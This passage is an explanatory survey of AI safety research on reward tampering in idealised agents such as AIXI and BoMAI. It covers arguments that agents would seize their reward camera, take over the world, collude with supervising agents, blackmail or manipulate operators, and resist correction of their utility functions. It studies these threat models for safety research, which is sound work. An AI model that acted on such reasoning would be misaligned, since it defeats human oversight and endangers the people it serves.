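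Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had also argued informally that AIXI would seize its reward channel. In a 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky about "tool AI", he wrote that Hutter had realised, after discussions with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward button. Hutter denied saying this and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have misremembered, but still recalled Hutter answering the concern with a version of AIXI that discounts the future so steeply that it would sit in its box and press its button unless it expected a disturbance within about five seconds. A colleague who had seemed to confirm Yudkowsky's account had actually overheard a conversation with another researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber.

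By 2005, Hutter had therefore published both manipulating teachers and hacking reward as possibilities, though he expected that AIXI would probably not hack its reward. People remember differently whether Yudkowsky ever persuaded him otherwise in conversation, but Hutter later co-wrote a paper with a much firmer conclusion.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the one that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some plan would then let AIXI take over the world and give itself maximum reward, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

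The word "probably" is needed here because AIXI can stop exploring before it learns what an untried action would do. Also, as long as nobody interferes with the key, AIXI's experience is equally consistent with the true hypothesis and with the hypothesis that reward depends on the quality of its work.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, explains how an agent could settle this question for itself. Cohen and Hutter summarised the paper in an article for The Decoder, and Cohen went through its assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

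The paper's main example removes the usual difficulty of deciding what to reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from its image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn how its actions affect the number and then improve the world.

Cohen's hosts asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. He replied that nobody has a convincing method for turning such a sentence into a program that selects actions as intended, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Without such a method, some physical system has to carry information about the goal to the agent. The argument would be the same if economic data sent over the internet replaced the box.

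Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards:

- The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent could hypothesise that reward equals the number displayed, the number the camera sees, or the number sent down a particular wire. It can separate the first two by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the distal hypothesis that reward equals the number displayed. From then on, it will try to maximise the number the camera sees.

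Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how plausible the agent finds the proximal hypothesis and how far ahead it plans. In this constructed example, the box shows 0.6 and the agent writes a 1 on the paper. Preparing the test costs it 1 unit of reward. If the proximal hypothesis is true and nobody removes the paper, the agent gains 0.4 at every later step. With p as the probability of the proximal hypothesis and N as the number of later steps it counts, the test is worthwhile when:

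p · 0.4 · N > 1

| Probability of the proximal hypothesis, p | Number of steps above which the test is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 250 |
| One in a billion | 2.5 billion |

Ring and Orseau assumed in a footnote that their agent had already explored enough to give the delusion box a high probability. In the example, a long-term planner has a reason to explore even if it considers the proximal hypothesis unlikely.

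### Six assumptions

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument relies on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. The agent does not begin by considering the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
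4. Testing the hypotheses costs the agent little.
5. If the agent can act in enough different ways, some course of action will probably give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal hypothesis. The last two concern what it can then do about people who would object.

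Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do very well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what each game rewards, then use the rest to score. He thinks many economically valuable tasks also require an agent to learn what counts as success while it works. He gives much the same answer to the objection that trained agents need not seek reward at all.

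He does not think the second assumption has to hold, and has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, unless their designers deliberately prevent this.

### From the camera to a contest for energy

An agent that only held up a sheet of paper would soon lose its reward, because people would take the paper away and switch the agent off. The best plan under the proximal hypothesis therefore includes preventing anyone from interfering.

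One of Cohen's hosts suggested that a machine clever enough to take over the world could more easily change one line of its own code, or set the memory cell that stores its reward to the maximum. Cohen answered that this would fail for the same reason as the paper. The agent could predict that its operators would notice and shut it down the next day, so altering the memory cell would be a good plan only if the agent also stopped them.

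In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids and cosmic rays as threats to the camera besides people, and argue that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk. It would want energy to build a fortress around the camera, while people would want some of that energy to grow food. By the sixth assumption, people would lose this contest. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave no energy for people to survive on.

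The conclusion depends on how much the agent values very small reductions in risk. In Cohen's example, an agent can raise its probability of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the agent counts a trillion future steps equally, and failure means receiving nothing, this improvement is worth about 900,000 units of reward. If it instead values each step 1% less than the one before, its whole future is worth at most 100 units, and the same improvement is worth about 0.00009. A precaution that reduced its reward by more than that would not be worth taking.

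Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave this way. Such an agent also has less reason to run the test, because an experiment takes up more of its planning horizon, so the fourth assumption fails. He and Hutter suggest that governments could ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people.

The second host wondered whether the two hypotheses mattered, since even an agent that wanted to maximise the number on the box might take over the world to stop anyone from lowering it. Cohen accepted that such an agent might seek power, but replied that the box by construction measures how good the world is, so anything that maximised the number would be good. The difference is clearer when a person types in how satisfied they are. An agent that believes its reward depends on the person's satisfaction has a reason not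 to seize power if the person would hate it, whereas one that believes its reward depends on the typed number can ignore what the person wants once it controls the keyboard.

### Where the assumptions might fail

The third assumption is the easiest to reject for specialised systems, and Cohen himself rejects it for a chess program. "I receive reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a method of scoring games that someone could tamper with. The program would also struggle to test the more complex theory by moving chess pieces.

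Under AIXI's prior, a theory that takes 30 more bits to describe than its rival starts with about a billionth of the rival's weight. In the earlier example, this would make the test worthwhile only over more than 2.5 billion steps. But an agent that works with computers and cameras already needs a detailed model of them. Cohen argues that representing reward as dependent on the camera, and not on the box, then adds little complexity.

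One of the hosts proposed teaching the agent the difference during training. The operators could put paper in front of the camera themselves and tell the agent that the resulting number was not its real reward. Cohen replied that they would need some signal, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. The agent could then adopt a modified proximal hypothesis, in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis still fits all the data and gives the agent a reason to control both the camera and the button.

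The modified hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, so the method might help if designers could repeat it often enough. Cohen would like researchers to investigate such approaches. If each complication added 10 bits under AIXI's prior, three of them would divide the proximal hypothesis's weight by about a billion. The calculation holds only if each new safeguard forces the agent to describe something new, but a capable agent might cover them all with one general idea, such as "reward is whatever finally reaches my program".

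One objection to the fifth assumption is that taking over the world is extremely hard, and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard. He also doubts that a weaker form of the argument applies to agents that can't do it, because people would shut down an agent that visibly misbehaved, and an agent that foresaw this would behave well. This makes the argument difficult to check in advance. An agent might behave well because its designers succeeded, or because it has discreetly tested the proximal hypothesis but does not yet have a safe way to use the result.

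Cohen also doubts that several agents would keep one another in check. Suppose people use moderately superhuman agents to supervise a much more capable one. If the supervisors also want to control their own rewards, the more capable agent can offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could work together on a defence against comets, which would protect both of their rewards.

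A designer could instead reward one agent for thwarting the other. Cohen expects this balance to collapse as soon as either side gains an advantage. He compares it to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide every time, but admits that he has no real justification for the comparison. His argument about supervisors is stronger, though it applies only to supervisors that themselves satisfy the assumptions. For example, a supervisor that cared only about its next few rewards would gain nothing from an offer of secure reward far in the future.

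### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already described an agent that would have no use for power over the outside world. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a variant of AIXI that acts in separate episodes and plans only for reward in the current one.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator replies in text and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and assigns a reward of 0 to any remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator is inside and the door has locked again. Each episode also has a time limit.

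BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards it was planning for. Taking over the world would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has no reason to seek power outside the room.

The operator is present so that BoMAI can attempt tasks that no program can score, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a research plan. The operator's presence is not a safety measure, and an automatic scoring system could replace the operator for simpler tasks.

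### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI doesn't choose its own experiments. In exploratory episodes, a second person, the mentor, selects its actions. The probability of such an episode is:

p = min(1, η · IG)

IG is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from the episode, and η is a constant the designers choose. IG resembles the measure used by the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA, but it covers uncertainty about both the world and how the mentor acts. In all other episodes, BoMAI follows the best plan according to its single most probable model of the world, whereas AIXI averages over all its models.

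The first theorem limits how often BoMAI needs the mentor. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. It explores in an episode with probability p, which is at most η · IG, where IG is the information it expects to gain by exploring. Each episode therefore brings an expected gain of at least p²/η. The sum of p² over all episodes must then be finite, so p tends to zero.

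The theorem does not imply that mentored episodes ever stop. If episode i had probability 1/i of being mentored, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentored episodes would grow without limit. The growth would be slow, reaching only about 14 in the first million episodes. The bound in the proof can be enormous, because it is inversely proportional to the prior weights of the true world-model and the mentor's true policy. A prior weight of 2^(−1000) for the true world-model would multiply the bound by about 10³⁰¹.

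Two further theorems show that BoMAI's predictions for an episode approach the true probabilities, whether the mentor or BoMAI chooses the actions. A fourth theorem follows from these and shows that, as the prediction errors shrink, BoMAI comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. Suppose BoMAI's model is wrong by at most 0.1 about the total reward from its own plan and from the mentor's. BoMAI chose its plan because the model rated it at least as highly as the mentor's, so its plan can earn at most 0.2 less.

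Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and expect BoMAI to do far better in practice. They suggest that, given enough data about cancer, BoMAI could work out how to propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was not especially good at studying the disease. This is speculation, and the theorem guarantees only performance at the mentor's level. All four results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses. A set of hypotheses large enough to ensure this makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice.

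### The memory cell

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. Cohen and colleagues note that it might not if it supposes that its real reward is the number eventually stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator enters. It could then try to trick the operator into leaving the room and afterward starting a process that changes the number stored for the episode that just ended.

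This is the same problem as with the box and the camera. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the entered and stored numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit the data. Even if the diagram correctly shows what the room allows, BoMAI could still act on the wrong hypothesis.

Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. They represent each world-model as a program that can use at most ℓ cells of memory for calculations during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. A model of the operator's reward can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving has to predict the operator's actions before the episode ends, which should take more memory.

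The prior gives a model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, and to a factor that depends on the program. Using 10 extra cells divides the weight by about 1,000 if β = 0.5, and by 10 billion if β = 0.1.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its reward corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. Their fifth theorem is that, by making β small enough, designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as they like. The proof has four steps:

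1. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as required for the actions BoMAI takes.
2. If β is small enough, this model will probably also come to use no more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model does.
3. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that.
4. The model BoMAI uses must therefore be benign.

The safety result depends on the third step, the Space Requirements Assumption. Simulating the room and the outside world plausibly takes more memory than simulating the room alone. But the assumption compares almost accurate models with a perfectly accurate one, and an almost accurate model might save memory by simplifying the room, then use that memory to predict what the operator does outside. Cohen and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that this becomes impossible once the permitted error is small enough.

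Cohen and colleagues looked for supporting evidence in the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, which ranked reinforcement-learning programs on standard tasks. Among programs that performed above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. They describe this as support for the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, and as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The pattern is weak evidence for the assumption itself, which covers every sufficiently accurate model that BoMAI could consider, including very compact ones that no programmer would write.

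The theorem also gives no bound on how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, since the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. They think it would learn this before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this argument is informal.

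### What BoMAI gives up

Even in the sealed room, BoMAI can manipulate or threaten the operator, methods that Hutter described in 2005, and it has a reason to do so if that brings more reward within the episode. The design limits what BoMAI has to gain this way to control over what happens in the room.

BoMAI will therefore try to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because the operator could discover mistakes later and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its previous proposal, so that the operator becomes a better judge over time.

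Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because its objective doesn't include the outside world. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat and can avoid them all, but BoMAI might have tricked the operator into helping.

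The short episodes also restrict what the operator can reward. If BoMAI designs a cancer treatment, the operator has to score the design before leaving the room, and so before any patient has tried it. The operator could report the results in a later episode, and BoMAI would learn from them, but it would not have considered them when it made the design. To reward BoMAI for how well the treatment worked, the designers would have to keep the episode open until the results came in, which would give BoMAI a reason to influence the trial.

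## Utility functions defined on the world instead of the input

BoMAI still maximises reward, and the sealed room only limits what it can gain by tampering. Another family of remedies has the agent maximise its own utility function instead. The agent applies this function to what it believes about the world, so a false reward or camera image no longer counts as success.

An agent can have a utility function and still use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did so because its goal test used only observations. To prevent this, the utility function must also depend on whatever causes the observations.

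### Dewey's alternative to reward

Daniel Dewey made an early case for this approach in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argues that AIXI-based agents far more intelligent than people will not adopt human goals if they seek reward. Designers can reward such agents when people get what they want, but this only makes human goals a means to reward. In Hibbard's summary of the argument, the agents will alter their environments to get rewards whether or not they achieve their designers' goals.

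Dewey's replacement is the observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser. Both kinds of agent predict possible futures, but they score them differently:

reward-seeking agent: value = Σ P(future | action) · (total reward received in that future)

O-maximiser: value = Σ P(future | action) · U(future)

U is a fixed function that the agent applies now to each future it considers. Suppose a scoring computer runs U on a cleaning robot's record and issues the result as a reward. Over ten steps, the robot can either clean, which U scores at 0.6 per step, or reprogram the computer to issue a reward of 1 at every step and leave the floor dirty, which U scores at 0.1 per step.

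| Plan | Value to a reward-seeking agent | Value to an O-maximiser with the same U |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 6 | 6 |
| Reprogram the computer | 10 | 1 |

The O-maximiser has no reason to tamper with the computer, but it might still falsify its evidence. A reader of Dewey's draft pointed out that an agent whose utility depends on its input could hijack the input channel, for example by putting a video screen in front of its cameras.

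A history also contains the agent's actions, which designers could use to guard against falsified images. Everitt and colleagues consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. For example, U could score any image of a clean floor as 0 if it follows the agent setting up a screen. But designers would have to anticipate every action that falsifies an image.

### Uncertainty about the utility function

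Dewey also describes value learners, for designers who can't say in advance what U should be. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what it has observed:

value = Σ P(future | action) · Σ P(U | future) · U(future)

The second sum is over the utility functions in the pool. Designers must supply the rule for P(U | future), which determines what counts as evidence about the right function.

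In this constructed example, a robot's owner wants either a clean floor or a quiet room, with equal probability. Cleaning scores 0.6 if the owner wants a clean floor, and standing still scores 1 if the owner wants quiet. The wrong choice scores 0. The robot can ask a neutral question, which reveals what the owner wants, or it can pressure the owner into answering "quiet".

| How the rule treats the answer | Value of asking neutrally | Value of applying pressure |
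|---|---|---|
| As evidence of what the owner wants | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| As settling what the owner wants | 0.8 | 1 |

Under the first rule, an answer given under pressure is uninformative because the owner would have said the same thing either way, so the robot would have to guess. Under the second rule, pressure makes the easier task the correct one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) establishes when value-learning agents have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

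Dewey's safeguard is that the agent can't deliberately make any particular utility function more probable if the probabilities are well behaved, as they are under the first rule. The post *value learners and wireheading* argues that this helps only if designers understand and trust the overall function the agent applies at the end of its planning horizon. An agent that instead starts with one utility function and a set of rules for updating it can develop in surprising ways, some of which resemble wireheading.

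### Can the two kinds of agent imitate each other?

Dewey showed that one can rewrite any agent as an O-maximiser. For an agent A, the utility function U is 1 if every action in the history is the one A would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The resulting O-maximiser behaves exactly like A, so one built from AIXI uses the delusion box whenever AIXI would.

In the online discussion of the draft, others argued that reward-seeking agents can also imitate O-maximisers. Hibbard proposed a reward that is 0 until the last step and then equals the O-maximiser's expected utility. An agent seeking this reward would behave like the O-maximiser, so Dewey's criticism of reward should apply to both. Tim Tyler suggested giving a reward-seeking agent false memories of having been trained before it was switched on. He argued that, with enough of these memories, it would respond to any finite set of inputs with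 whatever actions its trainer had chosen.

In a thread that Tyler (2011) started, Curt Welch agreed with Dewey that reward maximisers would wirehead, but thought that O-maximisers would too. He argued that a real O-maximiser would need hardware to calculate expected utility and a second part to pick actions that maximise the result, and concluded that this would make it a reward maximiser.

Dewey's construction shows that being an O-maximiser guarantees nothing about an agent's behaviour. An O-maximiser whose utility function U adds up its rewards is a reward-seeking agent, so any protection has to come from the choice of U.

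The arguments in the other direction are weaker. Dewey replied to Hibbard that rewards come from the environment, so defining a reward does not create one. Some device in the world would have to calculate and deliver the final reward, and a reward-seeking agent could gain by seizing the device. The two agents would then behave alike only until tampering became possible. Tyler's method avoids this only if the trainer already knows the right response to every possible input, including every opportunity to tamper.

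Welch confuses using a calculation with trying to increase its future output. An O-maximiser that considers altering its hardware uses its present U to score the future in which it has done so, and a higher number on the altered hardware does not raise that score. But engineers could build a two-part machine in which the second part tries to maximise whatever the first part will output later, and that machine would behave as Welch expected.

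### Infer a model, then calculate utility

Hibbard's 2012 paper addresses the falsified evidence that Dewey's fixed U leaves possible. Hibbard proposes that the agent should calculate utility in two steps:

1. It finds the program q that best explains its history, by maximising P(h | q) · ρ(q). The first factor measures how well the program fits the history, and the second favours short programs.
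2. It works out how probable each possible sequence of internal states z of that program is, and averages the utility over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The internal states represent facts that the agent may not observe, such as whether a floor is clean. If utility is 1 for a clean floor and 0 otherwise, and a robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 that the floor is clean, then u(h) is 0.9 whatever the camera shows. If the robot programs the delusion box to show a clean floor, an accurate model attributes the image to the box, so the probability does not rise.

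Hibbard based the idea on his own motives. He cares about his dogs, and when they are out of sight he judges their happiness by what he believes they are doing. If he watches a film, the images change his beliefs about its story but not about his dogs.

The agent can't apply such a utility function until it has a model, so Hibbard first gives it a separate training utility function. This makes the agent learn about its environment for a certain number of steps before it switches to the real utility function. During training, the agent can try the delusion box and learn what the box does.

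### A world with three variables

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. At each step:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, an error gives it the opposite value.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent normally observes the variables s and v, but never r. It also has a delusion box, an option to overwrite both observations with values of its choice. At every step it makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent's actions do not affect s, r or v.

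Without errors, the world passes through a cycle of seven states:

| State | s (seen) | r (hidden) | v (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | False |
| 2 | False | True | False |
| 3 | True | False | True |
| 4 | True | True | False |
| 5 | True | True | True |
| 6 | False | True | True |
| 7 | False | False | True |

If all three variables are false, they stay false until an error occurs.

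The agent can infer that r exists. Two variables have only four combinations of values, which is too few to explain a cycle of seven. And when the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something outside the observations must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program that tested 1,458 candidate rule sets of the simplest kind that could explain the cycle, and only the true rules fitted. He argues that the agent is very likely to learn them, though it could be misled if, for example, the random errors happened to coincide with one of its actions.

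Once the agent has this model, it matches the description in its utility function to r. It can then guess r with certainty at every step, because r always equals the previous value of s, which it has just seen. If it overwrites its observations, it has to predict s from older information, and the 1% errors accumulate. Hibbard proves that overwriting lowers expected utility but doesn't calculate by how much. His equations give these values for an agent that knew the full state before it began:

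| Consecutive steps overwritten | Expected utility of the next guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.961 |
| 70 | 0.723 |
| 700 | 0.500 |

After 700 steps, the agent would do about as well by tossing a coin. It gains nothing from the false values, because they are not r and do not help it guess r. But overwriting a single step loses only 0.01, so a small benefit from another source could make brief self-deception worthwhile.

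In the second example, the agent can see the variable that matters, s, which gets a new random value every four steps and otherwise stays the same. The agent has to guess the value of s at the next step. It can be certain three times out of four and is right half the time on the fourth, for an average accuracy of 0.875.

| What the guess has to match | Average utility with true observations | Average utility with permanent overwriting |
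|---|---|---|
| The variable s in the world | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The value shown to the agent | 0.875 | 1 |

Hibbard's agent is in the first row. An agent whose utility depended only on its observations would be in the second row, and it would set the value it observes to match its guess.

### Where model-based utility stops working

Hibbard describes the lack of a general proof as a limitation of his paper. He shows that two agents in two very small worlds do not deceive themselves, and explains why he expects the same of others. Neither agent can change the variables it is guessing, so the examples also don't test whether such an agent would do useful work.

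The incentive to keep observing depends on randomness. If the errors in the first example never occurred, every value in the second column of its table would be 1, because an agent with an accurate model could predict r forever without observing. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer places a higher value on continued observation. Such an agent would have no reason to use or avoid the delusion box.

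Designers also have to describe what the agent should look for before they know what its model will contain. According to Hibbard, they can define utility directly on an environment they know completely, such as chess. They know enough about the physical world to write descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, which the agent can match to something in its model. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function at all. Hibbard thinks every other kind of utility function faces a similar difficulty, since defining a reward that accurately specifies what the agent should do also requires considerable knowledge of the environment.

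A description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. Hibbard's example, a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. In Cohen's example of the box and the camera, "the number that shows how good the world is" could match either the number displayed on the box or the number the camera records. An agent that chose the second would still want to hold up a sheet of paper to the camera.

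In his 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that the method requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The argument is less reassuring for an agent that is wrong only about which part of its model its utility function refers to, because it could be very capable and still pursue the wrong thing.

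### Three ways to value a changed utility function

An agent with a good utility function might replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard compares this to becoming a methamphetamine addict. He says he doesn't become one because he values his health and his wife now and would stop valuing them as an addict. His 2012 paper proves that an agent will never change its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected utility and the environment can't read or write its program.

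Everitt and colleagues examine which part of an agent's reasoning provides this protection. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three agents:

- The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
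- The ignorant agent uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now.
- The realistic agent uses its present function and predicts how its changed self will act.

Suppose the agent has ten games left and expects a utility of 0.7 per game. With the new utility function, it would have no reason to play well, and would get 0.1 per game as measured by its original function.

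| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 7 | 1 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. They note that the hedonistic agent would still replace its utility function even if it correctly predicted how its changed self would behave, because it would judge that behaviour by the new function. The ignorant agent uses its current function but can't predict how the change will affect its behaviour, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change, because it predicts the effects and judges them by its current function.

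Everitt and colleagues' theorem for the realistic agent improves on Hibbard's. Hibbard had to assume that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, and with that assumption his result also holds for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. They show that whatever the realistic agent turns itself into will still act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

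The proof assumes that the agent's percepts don't depend on how it modifies itself, which excludes offers such as the Simpleton Gambit. It also covers only changes to the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might still alter the chess program to issue high rewards for lost games. A realistic agent whose utility function returns the latest reward, as AIXI's does, will protect that function and use the delusion box to satisfy it. To prevent the agent from either changing its utility function or using the delusion box, a designer needs a realistic agent whose utility depends on the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* later described separate design principles for preventing tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input.

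The realistic agent tries to keep its first utility function, and Everitt and colleagues list three drawbacks of this. If the designers made a mistake in the function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. If the designers make the agent explore more than its own estimates justify, it may remove the exploration.

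Dewey's value learner avoids the second problem in principle, because learning changes the probabilities that go into its rule for weighing utility functions but never the rule itself. Success again depends on whether the designers chose the right rule at the start.

### Pointing an agent at human values

The MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the remaining difficulty as finding stable pointers to value. If designers can write down the right utility function, an O-maximiser can use it directly and has no reason to tamper with it. But designers may be able to refer to human values only indirectly, for example as whatever a certain person approves of. An agent might then manipulate its sensors, or replace the values with a proxy such as the person's recorded approval, which Demski and Garrabrant would call a quotation of the values, and maximise that.

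*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that writing a utility function directly is extremely difficult or impossible for almost any goal people would want to give a general AI, because the function would have to assign consistent utilities to arbitrary states of a complex world. It concludes that in practice any such agent will use a utility function it has learned. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard also favours learning human values statistically over writing them as rules.

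Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, tries to make a pointer of this kind stable. The agent uses its model to simulate people, who assign values to possible histories, and combines those values into a utility. If it simulates people as they are just before each action, it can follow humanity's changing values, but it also gains by making people easier to please. Judging every action by people at a single fixed date removes that incentive. However, the designers want the date to move forward over time, and the agent might remove the mechanism that updates it because the updates conflict with the values it is currently maximising.

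Hibbard has events evaluated by people as they are just before each action, and gives a value of 0 to any action that increases utility by changing them. To detect such actions, the agent compares how people before and after the action would evaluate the same events. If the earlier people would value a week at 0.4 and the later people would value the same week at 0.9, the difference of 0.5 is due to the change in the people. The strictest version of the rule sets the action's value to 0 if the difference is positive at any later time. Looser versions use the average difference or its trend over time.

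The rule could also forbid actions that people would welcome. Successful treatment for depression might lead a patient to rate the same week more highly, and the comparison cannot distinguish this from manipulation. Hibbard doesn't claim to have proved that the rule works. The agent applies it to past actions and must learn from them which future actions to avoid, so he expects designers to rely on statistical confidence instead of logical proof.

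### Giving AIXI a different utility function

AIXI was originally defined to maximise a sum of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend it to a much wider class of utility functions, which can score any history of actions and percepts. They do so partly because of the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Hibbard's model-based utility and the goal-seeking agent's test are both calculated from a history, so whether the extended AIXI uses the delusion box depends on which function its designers choose.

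The extension must account for programs that stop producing percepts and for the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. With ordinary rewards, a history that stops has the value of the rewards received so far. A general utility function has no such default, so designers have to decide how good or bad each possible early ending is.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the real risk of death. They propose that it could instead represent ignorance, since a program that stops may just have failed to predict what comes next. The agent could then assume the worst possible continuation. They calculate this pessimistic value with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't add up to 1.

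The two interpretations agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise, they can differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives.

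| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter give the values for death and note that the pessimistic value of action 2 is higher. It is 4/3, because even the worst continuation brings this environment's smallest reward, 1, at every step. An agent that interprets the missing probability as ignorance would therefore take the action that an agent interpreting it as death would avoid. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

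Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it collects at step t. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. To rule out such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that later events can change the utility by less and less, shrinking towards zero, as the history gets longer. A designer who wants AIXI to clean a floor "eventually", with no penalty for delay, would have to change the goal before AIXI could have an optimal policy for it.

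## Learning from a reward signal that may be false

A utility function defined on the world helps only if designers can specify it. Rewards are easier to provide, because a person can reward a clean floor without defining cleanliness. Some researchers have therefore kept the reward signal but made the agent treat it as evidence about what its designers want. Dewey's value learner already worked this way in outline, but he left designers to find a rule that would stop the agent from manufacturing the evidence.

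### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a rule. Their model has these parts:

- The state, s, describes the world, including the agent's own sensors.
- The true utility function, u*, scores states. The agent doesn't know it.
- The inner reward, ř = u*(s), is what an honest judge issues after looking at the state.
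- The delusion function, d_s, turns the inner reward into the observed reward, r = d_s(ř).

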